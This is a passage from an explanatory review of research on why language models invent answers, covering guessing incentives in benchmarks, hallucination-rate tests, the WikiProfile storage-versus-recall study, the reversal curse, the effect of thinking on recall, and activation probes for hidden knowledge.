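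Chat training could correct this, but developers also want their models to do well on tests, and most tests give no credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, a model with a probability p of being right scores p on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. A model that guesses a random birthday for each of 365 people will average one right answer and 364 wrong ones, which is still a higher score than it would get by answering "I don't know" every time.

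Kalai and his co-authors propose penalties for wrong answers. If the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A penalty of one point makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of nine points only above 90%. The table gives the average score from answering, compared with zero for "I don't know".

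| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

They also want the instructions to state the threshold, so that a model can be graded on whether it responds appropriately. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but might rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

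This is good evidence of an incentive to guess, but it doesn't show how much of any particular model's guessing comes from that incentive. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different grading rules.

### How a familiar name can trigger an invented answer

Chat training teaches models to decline some questions. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how this works inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They broke its internal activity into features, patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

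One of the researchers' test questions was which sport Michael Batkin plays. When they presented it as a sentence to complete, with no chat format, the model answered "pickleball". In a chat, its reply was an apology for not finding a sports figure of that name. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features linked to known people and known answers suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball".

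The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals for known and unknown names. They too could make a model refuse questions about people it recognized, or invent facts about people it didn't, by manipulating these signals.

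The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the particular fact is missing. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model declined to answer. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined that question too. Recognising the name was apparently enough to switch off the default refusal, and the model then named a plausible paper.

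This explanation has gaps. The researchers often had to change features far beyond their normal strength to see an effect, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. They also chose to report cases that their method could explain. Still, the Karpathy example shows how a model can correctly treat a person as familiar but wrongly treat the answer as known.

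### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that measures guessing separately from accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, which has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer without tools, and each reply receives one of four grades: correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The company then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

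hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This is the number of wrong answers a model gave divided by the number of questions it failed to answer correctly. It is not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

Hallucination rates vary widely among leading models. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, at certain effort settings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, but a hallucination rate of about 57%. That rate can be calculated from its net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. About 12% of its replies were incorrect answers, out of the 21% that were not correct.

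A model can therefore have a high rate and still know a great deal. Fable got only about one question in eight wrong, but its rate was 57% because it answered most of the others correctly and declined few. The rate can even rise as a model learns. If Fable correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all ones it now declines, its rate would rise to 60%. Nor does a low rate show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, which has under 2 billion parameters, had a rate of only 8%.

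Comparisons over time support the same conclusion. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, on an earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Despite the pressure to guess that Kalai and his co-authors describe, developers can evidently reduce guessing a lot without making a model less accurate. Some have reduced it much more than others.

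Rates from different tests aren't comparable, even when they share a name. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company cut to 2% within hours. These figures are so far below 51% that they must measure something different.

### What an invented answer is evidence of

The three dates DeepSeek-V3 gave are strong evidence that it hadn't learned Kalai's birthday, or remembered it too faintly to make a practical difference. They are almost no evidence about its other knowledge, because even a model that knew history and physics very well would have to guess a birthday it had never seen.

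The three dates contradict each other, but they could still come from a model with coherent probabilities. If a model gave every date a probability of 1/365, sampling from those probabilities would produce this kind of disagreement. The error is presenting a one-in-365 guess as an answer.

That fault looks like poor judgement of the model's own limits, and in the Karpathy case it probably was, but guessing alone doesn't prove this. If wrong answers lost no marks, a model that could perfectly distinguish what it knew from what it didn't would still guess every time. To tell bad judgement from a learned habit of guessing, we could state a penalty in the prompt and see whether the model starts to decline the questions it would have got wrong. Researchers can also probe its internal activations for signs of uncertainty.

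Invented answers often fit what a model does know. When Kalai and his co-authors asked GPT-4o for the title of Kalai's dissertation, it invented one about boosting and online algorithms. This was close to the real title, "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". The model also correctly named Carnegie Mellon University, but gave the year as 2002 instead of 2001. This suggests that the model had some relevant facts and filled in the rest, although a loose association between Kalai's name and his field could have produced much the same title.

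An invented answer would be evidence of incoherence if it conflicted with something the model had stored. For example, if DeepSeek-V3 could reliably say that Kalai was born in autumn, then answering "15 June" would mean it had failed to connect two closely related pieces of information. We would have to ask it for both the season and the date to find out.

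## Facts that are stored but not recalled

Language models sometimes make errors about facts that their training text covers well, such as Harry Shearer's nationality. Calderon and colleagues, at Google Research and the Technion, built a test called WikiProfile to measure how many of a model's errors involve facts it has stored. It contains ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

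### How WikiProfile tells storage from recall

Each fact links two things, such as a band and the club where it first played. The one that comes first in the Wikipedia text is the subject, and the other is the object. The answer to a direct question is the object, and the answer to a reverse question is the subject. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The article names the band before the bassist, so the direct question is who the bassist was, and the reverse question is which band he formed.

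The ten questions fall into three groups:

- Two test whether the model has encoded the fact. Both include the opening of the article, cut off before Paterson's name. The model either continues the text or answers a question about the bassist.
- Four test whether the model knows the fact without that passage. They are a direct and a reverse question, each in wording close to Wikipedia's and in a conversational version.
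- Four repeat the knowledge questions as multiple choice, with four options.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, at a temperature of 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the thirteen, graded the replies. If c replies to a question q are correct and i are incorrect, the question's grade is:

g(q) = c / (c + i)

Partly correct replies and refusals do not count. The two definitions are then:

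- A model has *encoded* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions.
- A model *knows* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four knowledge questions.

Calderon and colleagues always measure encoding without thinking, since a model that thinks might work the fact out from other facts. They measure knowledge both ways, which gives five profiles:

- *Direct recall*: the model has encoded the fact and knows it without thinking.
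- *Recall with thinking*: it has encoded the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- *Recall failure*: it has encoded the fact but does not know it even with thinking.
- *Inference without encoding*: it has not encoded the fact but knows it with thinking.
- *Encoding failure*: it has not encoded the fact and does not know it either way.

Suppose that a model gives these numbers of right and wrong replies about Oasis's first gig. The counts are invented.

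| Question | Without thinking | Grade | With thinking | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage about Oasis, to continue | 7 right, 1 wrong | 0.88 | not used | |
| The same passage, then a question | 8 right | 1.00 | not used | |
| Where did Oasis first play? | 6 right, 2 wrong | 0.75 | 8 right | 1.00 |
| The same, in conversational wording | 5 right, 2 wrong | 0.71 | 8 right | 1.00 |
| Which band first played at the Boardwalk? | 2 right, 6 wrong | 0.25 | 7 right, 1 wrong | 0.88 |
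| The same, in conversational wording | 4 right, 4 wrong | 0.50 | 6 right, 1 wrong | 0.86 |

Two rows have only seven graded replies, because one reply was partly correct ("a club in Manchester") and another was "I don't know". The model has encoded the fact but does not know it without thinking, because it fails both reverse questions (a grade of exactly 0.50 is not enough to pass). With thinking, it passes all four questions, so the profile is recall with thinking. If it had still failed one reverse question, the profile would be recall failure, even though the model always got the direct questions right.

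### How much the models store and how much they recall

The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for three of the models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were among the strongest in the study, and Gemma 3 27B is a smaller open model.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
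| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had encoded 95%. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of the facts, respectively, despite having encoded them. Thinking reduced these failures to 11% and 12%. The paper's introduction gives the range without thinking as 25–33%, but its results section and Calderon and colleagues' August 2026 summary give 26–34%, which matches the detailed results of 25.8% and 33.7%.

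Missing facts therefore explain few of these models' errors on this test. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 87% of the facts that it could not recall even with thinking.

Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores more than what it can recall. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But a model can only fail to recall what it has encoded, and the smallest model had encoded very little. Direct recall rose from 6% of encoded facts to 47%, so the larger models were also much better at recall, although they still failed on about half of what they had stored.

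Recall is worst for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of five points. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Thinking narrowed the recall gap to 12.5 points. Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text, so the true effect of rarity could be larger. The smaller Gemma models had also encoded a much smaller share of the rare facts than of the popular ones.

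Reverse questions are harder as well. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse questions. Thinking cut this gap from nine points to two. All of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions.

### The reversal curse

The difficulty with reverse questions was known before WikiProfile. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named it in *The Reversal Curse* and demonstrated it with made-up facts, which let them control the order of names and descriptions in the training text. They invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them, which means they trained the existing model further on this small collection of text. The description always came before the name for 30 celebrities and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different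 wordings.

When the description came before the name in the training text, GPT-3 correctly named the person from the description 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it never did, and it assigned the right name about the same probability as a random name from the same set.

Berglund and colleagues tried to eliminate the failure by using models of different sizes and families, adding examples of other facts stated in both orders, and expanding the training set to 40,000 documents, but nothing helped. Yet when they put a fact in the prompt, even the smallest version of GPT-3 could reverse it almost every time, inferring from "Hawthorne is the composer" that the composer is Hawthorne. It did not do this with facts it had learned in training.

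They tentatively suggest that training changes only what helps with the current prediction. When the model is trained to predict "Abyssal Melodies" after "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of", training adjusts what the model computes from Hawthorne's name. That step doesn't reward the model for producing the name when given the title.

An experiment by Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, supports this. They trained models to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence, rather than always to predict the next word. On the invented celebrities, this raised accuracy on reverse questions from near zero to 86% for BERT-Large, an older model that reads in both directions, and to 45% for a version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. When they repeated the training without ever hiding the name that the reverse question would ask for, accuracy fell to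 0% for both models, which shows that a model learns to produce a name from a description only if it is trained to do so.

The curse also affects real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. They then asked about the children of each parent in the resulting 1,573 parent-child pairs. GPT-4 named the celebrity in at least one of ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. For example, it correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name her son. GPT-4 had already given every one of these facts in the other direction, so it must have learned the ones it failed to recall. Some of the failures could come from chat training that discourages answers about private individuals, but the Llama-1 models, which had no chat training, also did much better on parents than on children.

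People write "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" far more often than they write about Pfeiffer and mention her son. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that more text does not solve this, because a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. A popular fact will probably appear in both orders somewhere in a large collection, but a rare one may appear in only one, which connects the two weaknesses that WikiProfile revealed.

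A fair test has to reverse the relation as well as the names. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, the reverse of "is the mother of" is "is a child of". Even then, the reverse question may have more than one correct answer. One WikiProfile fact is that the film "There's Still Tomorrow" premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. Many films premiere at a festival, so the reverse question has to name the director too. Otherwise, a tester could mark a model wrong for naming another film that premiered there.

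*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the training data raised a 1-billion-parameter model from almost no correct reversals to 50%. The model predicts text from left to right, so the result is evidence against some researchers' view that the curse is an unavoidable limit of such models.

### Recognising an answer that the model cannot produce

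Reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones in WikiProfile's multiple-choice format, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it.

An earlier study suggests another explanation. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on facts about the celebrities invented by Berglund and colleagues. They then gave the models a description and asked for the name, both as an open question and with four names to choose from. They scored replies to the open questions by how many words of the right answer they contained.

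| Order in the training text | Score on the open question | Accuracy with four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | under 4% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

In the top row, as in the WikiProfile result, the models recognised names that they could not produce. The bottom row is stranger, because these models could name the person without help but did little better or worse than the 25% expected from guessing when the right name was among the options.

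Both rows make sense if the models begin with the names. When the options include Uriah Hawthorne, a model trained on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of..." can recall what he did and compare it with the description. Doing this for each option replaces one reverse question with four direct ones. A model that learned the description first cannot recall anything from his name, so the options don't help it and apparently distract it from recalling the name from the description. Lin and colleagues checked this by asking the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. In 70–100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question, the fact they wrote began with a name. One model had learned that Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but when given the options, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose him.

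The same route would work for the Boardwalk. A model given "Oasis" as one of four bands can recall where Oasis first played, even if it has no link from the club to the band. WikiProfile's multiple-choice results therefore confirm that the models have stored the fact, but not that they have stored it in both directions. Lin and colleagues studied small models that had learned the facts through fine-tuning, and larger models may have other routes. But starting from the options is so simple that we would need to rule it out before concluding anything about a reverse link.

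### Why thinking helps with one-step facts

Saying where Oasis first played doesn't require step-by-step reasoning, so it is odd that thinking helps models answer such questions. Gekhman and colleagues studied why, using 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

Thinking did not help more with the questions that SimpleQA Verified labels as multi-step than with the rest, which suggests that those questions do not account for the gains. There were fewer than 100 multi-step questions, though, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, from Columbia University, independently found that preventing models from thinking made them worse at recalling facts, by 6.9 percentage points on average.

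Part of the explanation is that every token a model generates gives it another round of computation before it has to answer. The experiment described earlier tested this by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with repeated "Let me think." filler. The filler raised the model's accuracy on EntityQuestions from 45.7% to 55.4%.

The model did worse with a single "Let me think." than with the phrase repeated, which counts against the possibility that it simply works better in its thinking mode, whatever the length of the text. When asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking. Its thinking had only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not carry out. Repeating "Let me think." also produced 2018, but using it once did not. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit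 of this filler grew until the text reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

The content of a model's thinking also affects what it recalls. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. When it was allowed to think, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, meaning that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall.

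To test for priming, they extracted the facts from the model's thinking and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then switched thinking off and supplied the remaining facts with the question. In the Nepal example, the model correctly named the tenth king when given the first nine, but named the seventh when given filler of the same length. Over the full sets of questions, the facts also helped considerably more than filler. This was still true after the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, so the model was not simply copying it.

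How much of the gain comes from computation and how much from facts depends on the measure. With its own thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, after the researchers dropped a few questions from each set. With meaningless filler instead, it averaged only slightly less, 26.2% and 55.4%, so for a single answer most of the gain seems to come from computation. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gain to facts, but they measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct, with k up to 100. On that measure, filler fell well short of real thinking, while a short list of facts recovered most of the benefit.

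A drawback of priming is that the model may prime itself with falsehoods. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 samples of thinking per question. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

| Facts in the thinking | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, so samples with false facts would be less accurate even if those facts did no harm. When the researchers compared samples for the same question, the gap in accuracy shrank but did not disappear. The false facts still may not have caused the wrong answers, because an earlier mistake in the sample could have caused both. Inserting a false fact into otherwise sound thinking would test this more directly. Whatever the cause, keeping only samples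 whose facts were all correct raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

In WikiProfile, as described earlier, thinking rescued a much larger share of encoded facts than of others. It rescued 5–20% of the facts that a model had not encoded, according to the paper's text. One caption says 5–15%, but the detailed results give about 19% for GPT-5-mini. For the strongest models, the percentage is based on very few cases. Gemini 3 Pro had failed to encode only about 40 facts, and thinking rescued about six of them.

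These figures are for models trained to think. When Calderon and colleagues asked the Gemma 3 models to work step by step, the larger ones more often got at least one of eight answers right but less often got nearly all of them right. That looks more like varied guessing than better recall.

When thinking lets a model answer a reverse question it would otherwise miss, that does not prove it has stored the reverse link either. The model can list Manchester bands, recall where each first played, much as Lin and colleagues' models did with the options they were given, and then name Oasis using only the link from band to club.

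### How far the definitions produce the result

A model has encoded a fact if it passes one of two tests, but it has to pass all four to know it. This alone would create a gap. Suppose that a model had the same chance r of passing every question, with or without the passage, and that the results were independent. Then:

P(encoded) = 1 − (1 − r)²

P(known) = r⁴

If r is 0.9, the model counts as encoding 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%. If r is 0.8, the figures are 96% and 41%. By construction, this model is no worse at recall than at reproducing training text, yet it appears to have a severe recall problem. The calculation also produces a pattern like the one found for rare facts. If popular facts had an r of 0.9 and rare ones 0.8, the gap between them would be three percentage points for encoding and 25 for knowledge.

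The true distortion is smaller because real results are not independent: a model that passes one question about a fact will tend to pass the others. GPT-5's results give some idea of the distortion's size. GPT-5 failed to know 35% of the facts it had encoded, and about half of that figure depends on requiring reverse recall. When only the two direct questions are required, GPT-5 still could not reliably answer both wordings for 17% of encoded facts.

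Calderon and colleagues also tried five thresholds other than 0.5. The strongest models had still encoded nearly all the facts at a threshold of 0.99, which requires every graded reply to an encoding question to be right. More than 10% of facts were known only with thinking at every threshold. Their Gemini-based grader agreed with one based on GPT-5 on 98.2% of 4,160 replies. Counting only encoded facts could favour direct questions, which have the same answers as the encoding questions, so they repeated the comparison with all facts. They also repeated it separately for people, places and other types of answer, in case the reverse questions asked for harder types. The reverse questions were still harder each time.

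None of these checks removes the difference between "at least one" and "all". A cleaner comparison would ask the same question with and without the passage, using the same threshold in both cases.

The passage could also help a model guess the fact, since its roughly 100 words may include a place, a date and several names. To limit this, the researchers had a model select facts that the passage did not give away, and about two-thirds of the candidates failed a further check. Gemma 3 1B reproduced only 14% of the facts when given the same passages, which suggests that guessing from the passage is hard. A stronger model could still make better guesses from the same clues. The 0.99 threshold rules out occasional lucky guesses, but not a correct guess that the model makes every time. Testing a model on passages about events after its training ended would show how often it can guess correctly,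 because it could not have encoded those facts.

A model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with four options has less than a 3% chance of being right in more than half of eight attempts. If it can narrow the options to two, the chance rises to 36%. The question about Bobby Paterson's band shows how a model can rule out an option without knowing the answer. It says that three members came from Friends Again, which is one of the options, so a careful reader can eliminate that option without knowing anything about Scottish music.

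This conclusion is limited mainly by the choice of facts, which come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Developers probably make sure to include these in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash had encoded 91% of the facts, but with thinking turned off it answered only 21% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified. Those questions are harder by design, and we do not know how many of the facts behind them it had encoded. The finding that strong models have stored nearly everything therefore applies only to facts in Wikipedia summaries, not to facts like Adam Kalai's birthday.

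Together, these objections suggest a simpler account, in which a model stores some facts more strongly than others. It can recall a strongly stored fact however the question is asked, but needs a passage or some thinking to recall a weaker one. "Encoded" and "known" are then two thresholds of the same strength. This would fit the weak memories that Wang and colleagues produced by making a model learn too many facts. It would also explain why thinking helps a model recall encoded facts more often than others, since they start closer to the threshold for "known".

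The reversal experiments show that weak storage cannot fully explain failures of recall, because a weakly stored fact would be hard to recall from every direction. GPT-3 named the invented celebrities almost perfectly in one direction, but in the other the right name was no more likely than a random one. Similarly, Lin and colleagues' models scored up to 94% on an open question but close to chance on a multiple-choice version of it.

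### Whether recall tied to context is a form of incoherence

A model may correctly name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but say "I don't know" when asked who her son is. These answers are incomplete but consistent. They would contradict each other if the model named another man as her only son. Many recall failures are therefore gaps, which become contradictions only when the model guesses. How often it guesses depends partly on whether chat training has taught it to decline to answer.

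The probabilities behind the answers are harder to excuse. Suppose that a model gives the Boardwalk a 90% probability as the site of Oasis's first gig, and a 0.1% probability for each of 999 other bands. If all 1,000 bands are equally likely beforehand, the probability that a band which first played there is Oasis should be:

0.9 / (0.9 + 999 × 0.001) ≈ 47%

A model with the reversal curse might give Oasis the same 0.1% as any other band, which conflicts with its answers about where each band played. GPT-3 behaved this way with the invented celebrities. Berglund and colleagues note that models learn to predict what people write, which is not always true, so their probabilities for text need not obey this rule exactly. But writers' habits are unlikely to explain a drop from 47% to 0.1%.

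Recall that works in only one direction is a form of incoherence by the definition used here, but a narrow one. The same model can reverse a fact correctly when the fact is in the prompt, so its grasp of the relation is sound. It lacks a connection between two ways of reaching the same information. This partly supports Marcus's claim that models fail to combine what they have processed into something stable, but not the stronger claim that the information is missing.

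Training can teach a model to answer in both directions without connecting a fact to its reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the internal activity of models that had learned to do this. If a model stored one fact that it could use either way, its activity for "A is B" and for the reverse should be more alike than its activity for two unrelated facts. In Gemma, the activity was not noticeably more alike. A simple classifier could not distinguish the change in activity from a fact to its reverse from the change to an unrelated fact. In BERT-Large, the confusion was mainly between the reverse and other facts about the same subject. The researchers conclude that both models had probably stored the two directions as separate entries. Their measurements could have missed a more complicated link, and both models are small.

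If that is right, a model can give coherent answers because training happened to cover both directions, and its answers could become inconsistent again if later training changed only one direction. Berglund and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers edited a fact inside a model and found that the change did not carry over to the reverse direction.

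## What a model's internal activations reveal about its wrong answers

Most of the evidence so far about what models have stored comes from their answers. Anyone who can download a model's parameters can also record its activations, the numbers it computes between reading a question and producing the next token. If a model's activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones when its output does not, a wrong answer is weak evidence of what it has stored.

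### How a probe works

A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. People cannot interpret these numbers directly, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations alone.

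To train a probe for truth, they run the model on thousands of statements that they have labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They usually record the activations at the last token, the only one that can reflect the whole statement, since the model processes text from left to right. A linear probe then computes:

P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to match the labels and leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers then test the probe on new statements and often report the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

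A high AUC shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups. But the groups may differ in ways other than truth, and the model may not use the information. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, writes that linear probing "establishes accessibility, not use". Lee asked Gemma 3 4B to label 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and it chose the right label for 55%. When Lee reduced its answers to two categories, coherent and not coherent, they scored 67%. A probe's accuracy at separating the same two categories, averaged over both, was 79%, or 12 points higher.

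### Early claims that models represent truth

Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) found a way to train probes without labels. They paired each statement x⁺ with its negation x⁻ and trained the probe to minimise:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + (the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises a probe if its two probabilities do not add up to 1, and the second penalises it if both are near 0.5. According to Levinstein and Herrmann's summary of the results in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the probes were often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) also had good results with labelled statements. Hadas Orgad and colleagues (2024) studied answers that models had generated themselves, and reported that a model sometimes encodes the right answer while generating a wrong one.

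In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe could classify single statements correctly by detecting the model's uncertainty. For example, if a model is unsure who makes a certain bus, its activations may show that "BMW" is doubtful even if they don't contain the real manufacturer's name.

### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman and his co-authors therefore compare many answers to the same question. They give each answer a score S and define the model's knowledge as the share of pairs, each made up of a right answer a and a plausible wrong answer ã, in which the right one scores higher:

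K = (number of pairs with S(a) > S(ã)) / (total number of pairs)

K depends on whether the scores are external or internal. External scores use only the model's token probabilities. They include the probability of generating the answer, with or without an adjustment for length, and P(True), the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score is the output of a linear probe applied to the model's activations for the question and answer together. A model has *hidden knowledge* if K is higher with the internal score than with any external one.

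One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The table shows the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
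| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none. P(True) ranks "Volvo" above two wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above three, and the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" does not count as a correct ranking. The probe ranks the correct answer above the wrong one in all eight pairs.

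A perfect K is only limited evidence of knowledge here. The probe scores all six answers below 0.5, so it would reject every one if we used it to judge them separately. The question also contains the word "Volvo", and a probe that simply favoured answers repeating a word from the question would get the same 8/8. A pattern across many questions and several kinds of fact is harder to explain by word repetition.

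### What Inside-Out found

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model generated one answer to each question by greedy decoding and sampled another 1,000. For the 64% of questions where the reference answer was not among these, the researchers added it. They trained the probes on about 2,000 other questions, so the probes could not have learned the tested facts from their own training.

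K was higher with the probe than with any external score for every model and every kind of fact. The average relative gap was 40%, as it would be with an internal K of 0.70 and an external K of 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, and it did especially well for Llama. Asking Llama to check an answer therefore recovered much of the information the probe found, even when Llama was unlikely to generate that answer itself.

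For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. A stricter count, 7.2%, includes only questions for which the model never generated a right answer in any wording and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

How surprising this is depends on the number of wrong answers. A random ranking would put the right answer first one time in five if there were four wrong ones, but only one time in 100 if there were 99. The result is harder to dismiss because the researchers trained the probe on right answers from greedy decoding and wrong answers from high-temperature sampling. If the probe learned any shortcut from this, it would be to favour answers that the model was likely to generate, which would make it rank the answers in question lower.

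The probe was of limited help in correcting errors. The model answered 21.2% of the questions correctly with greedy decoding, and 23.7% when the researchers chose the sampled answer that the probe scored highest. Accuracy reached 32.0% when they added missing right answers to the candidates, but that requires knowing the right answers in advance.

### Tests on newer models

These were small models from 2024, and the method required too much computation for Gekhman and his co-authors to test larger ones. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports a related test that includes two newer models. Before a model had written anything, probes predicted whether it knew the answer to a question or got it wrong in all eight attempts. The AUC was 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B. The length of the question and the popularity of its subject were much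 weaker predictors, with AUCs of at most 0.60. The newer models' activations therefore still indicate whether they can answer a question. The signal was weaker in the larger models, but three models from two families are too few to show that size was the reason. The test also doesn't show whether the activations contain the right answer when the model gets a question wrong.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the model's output probabilities. They asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, but Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "YES" every time. A probe of its internal activations separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964.

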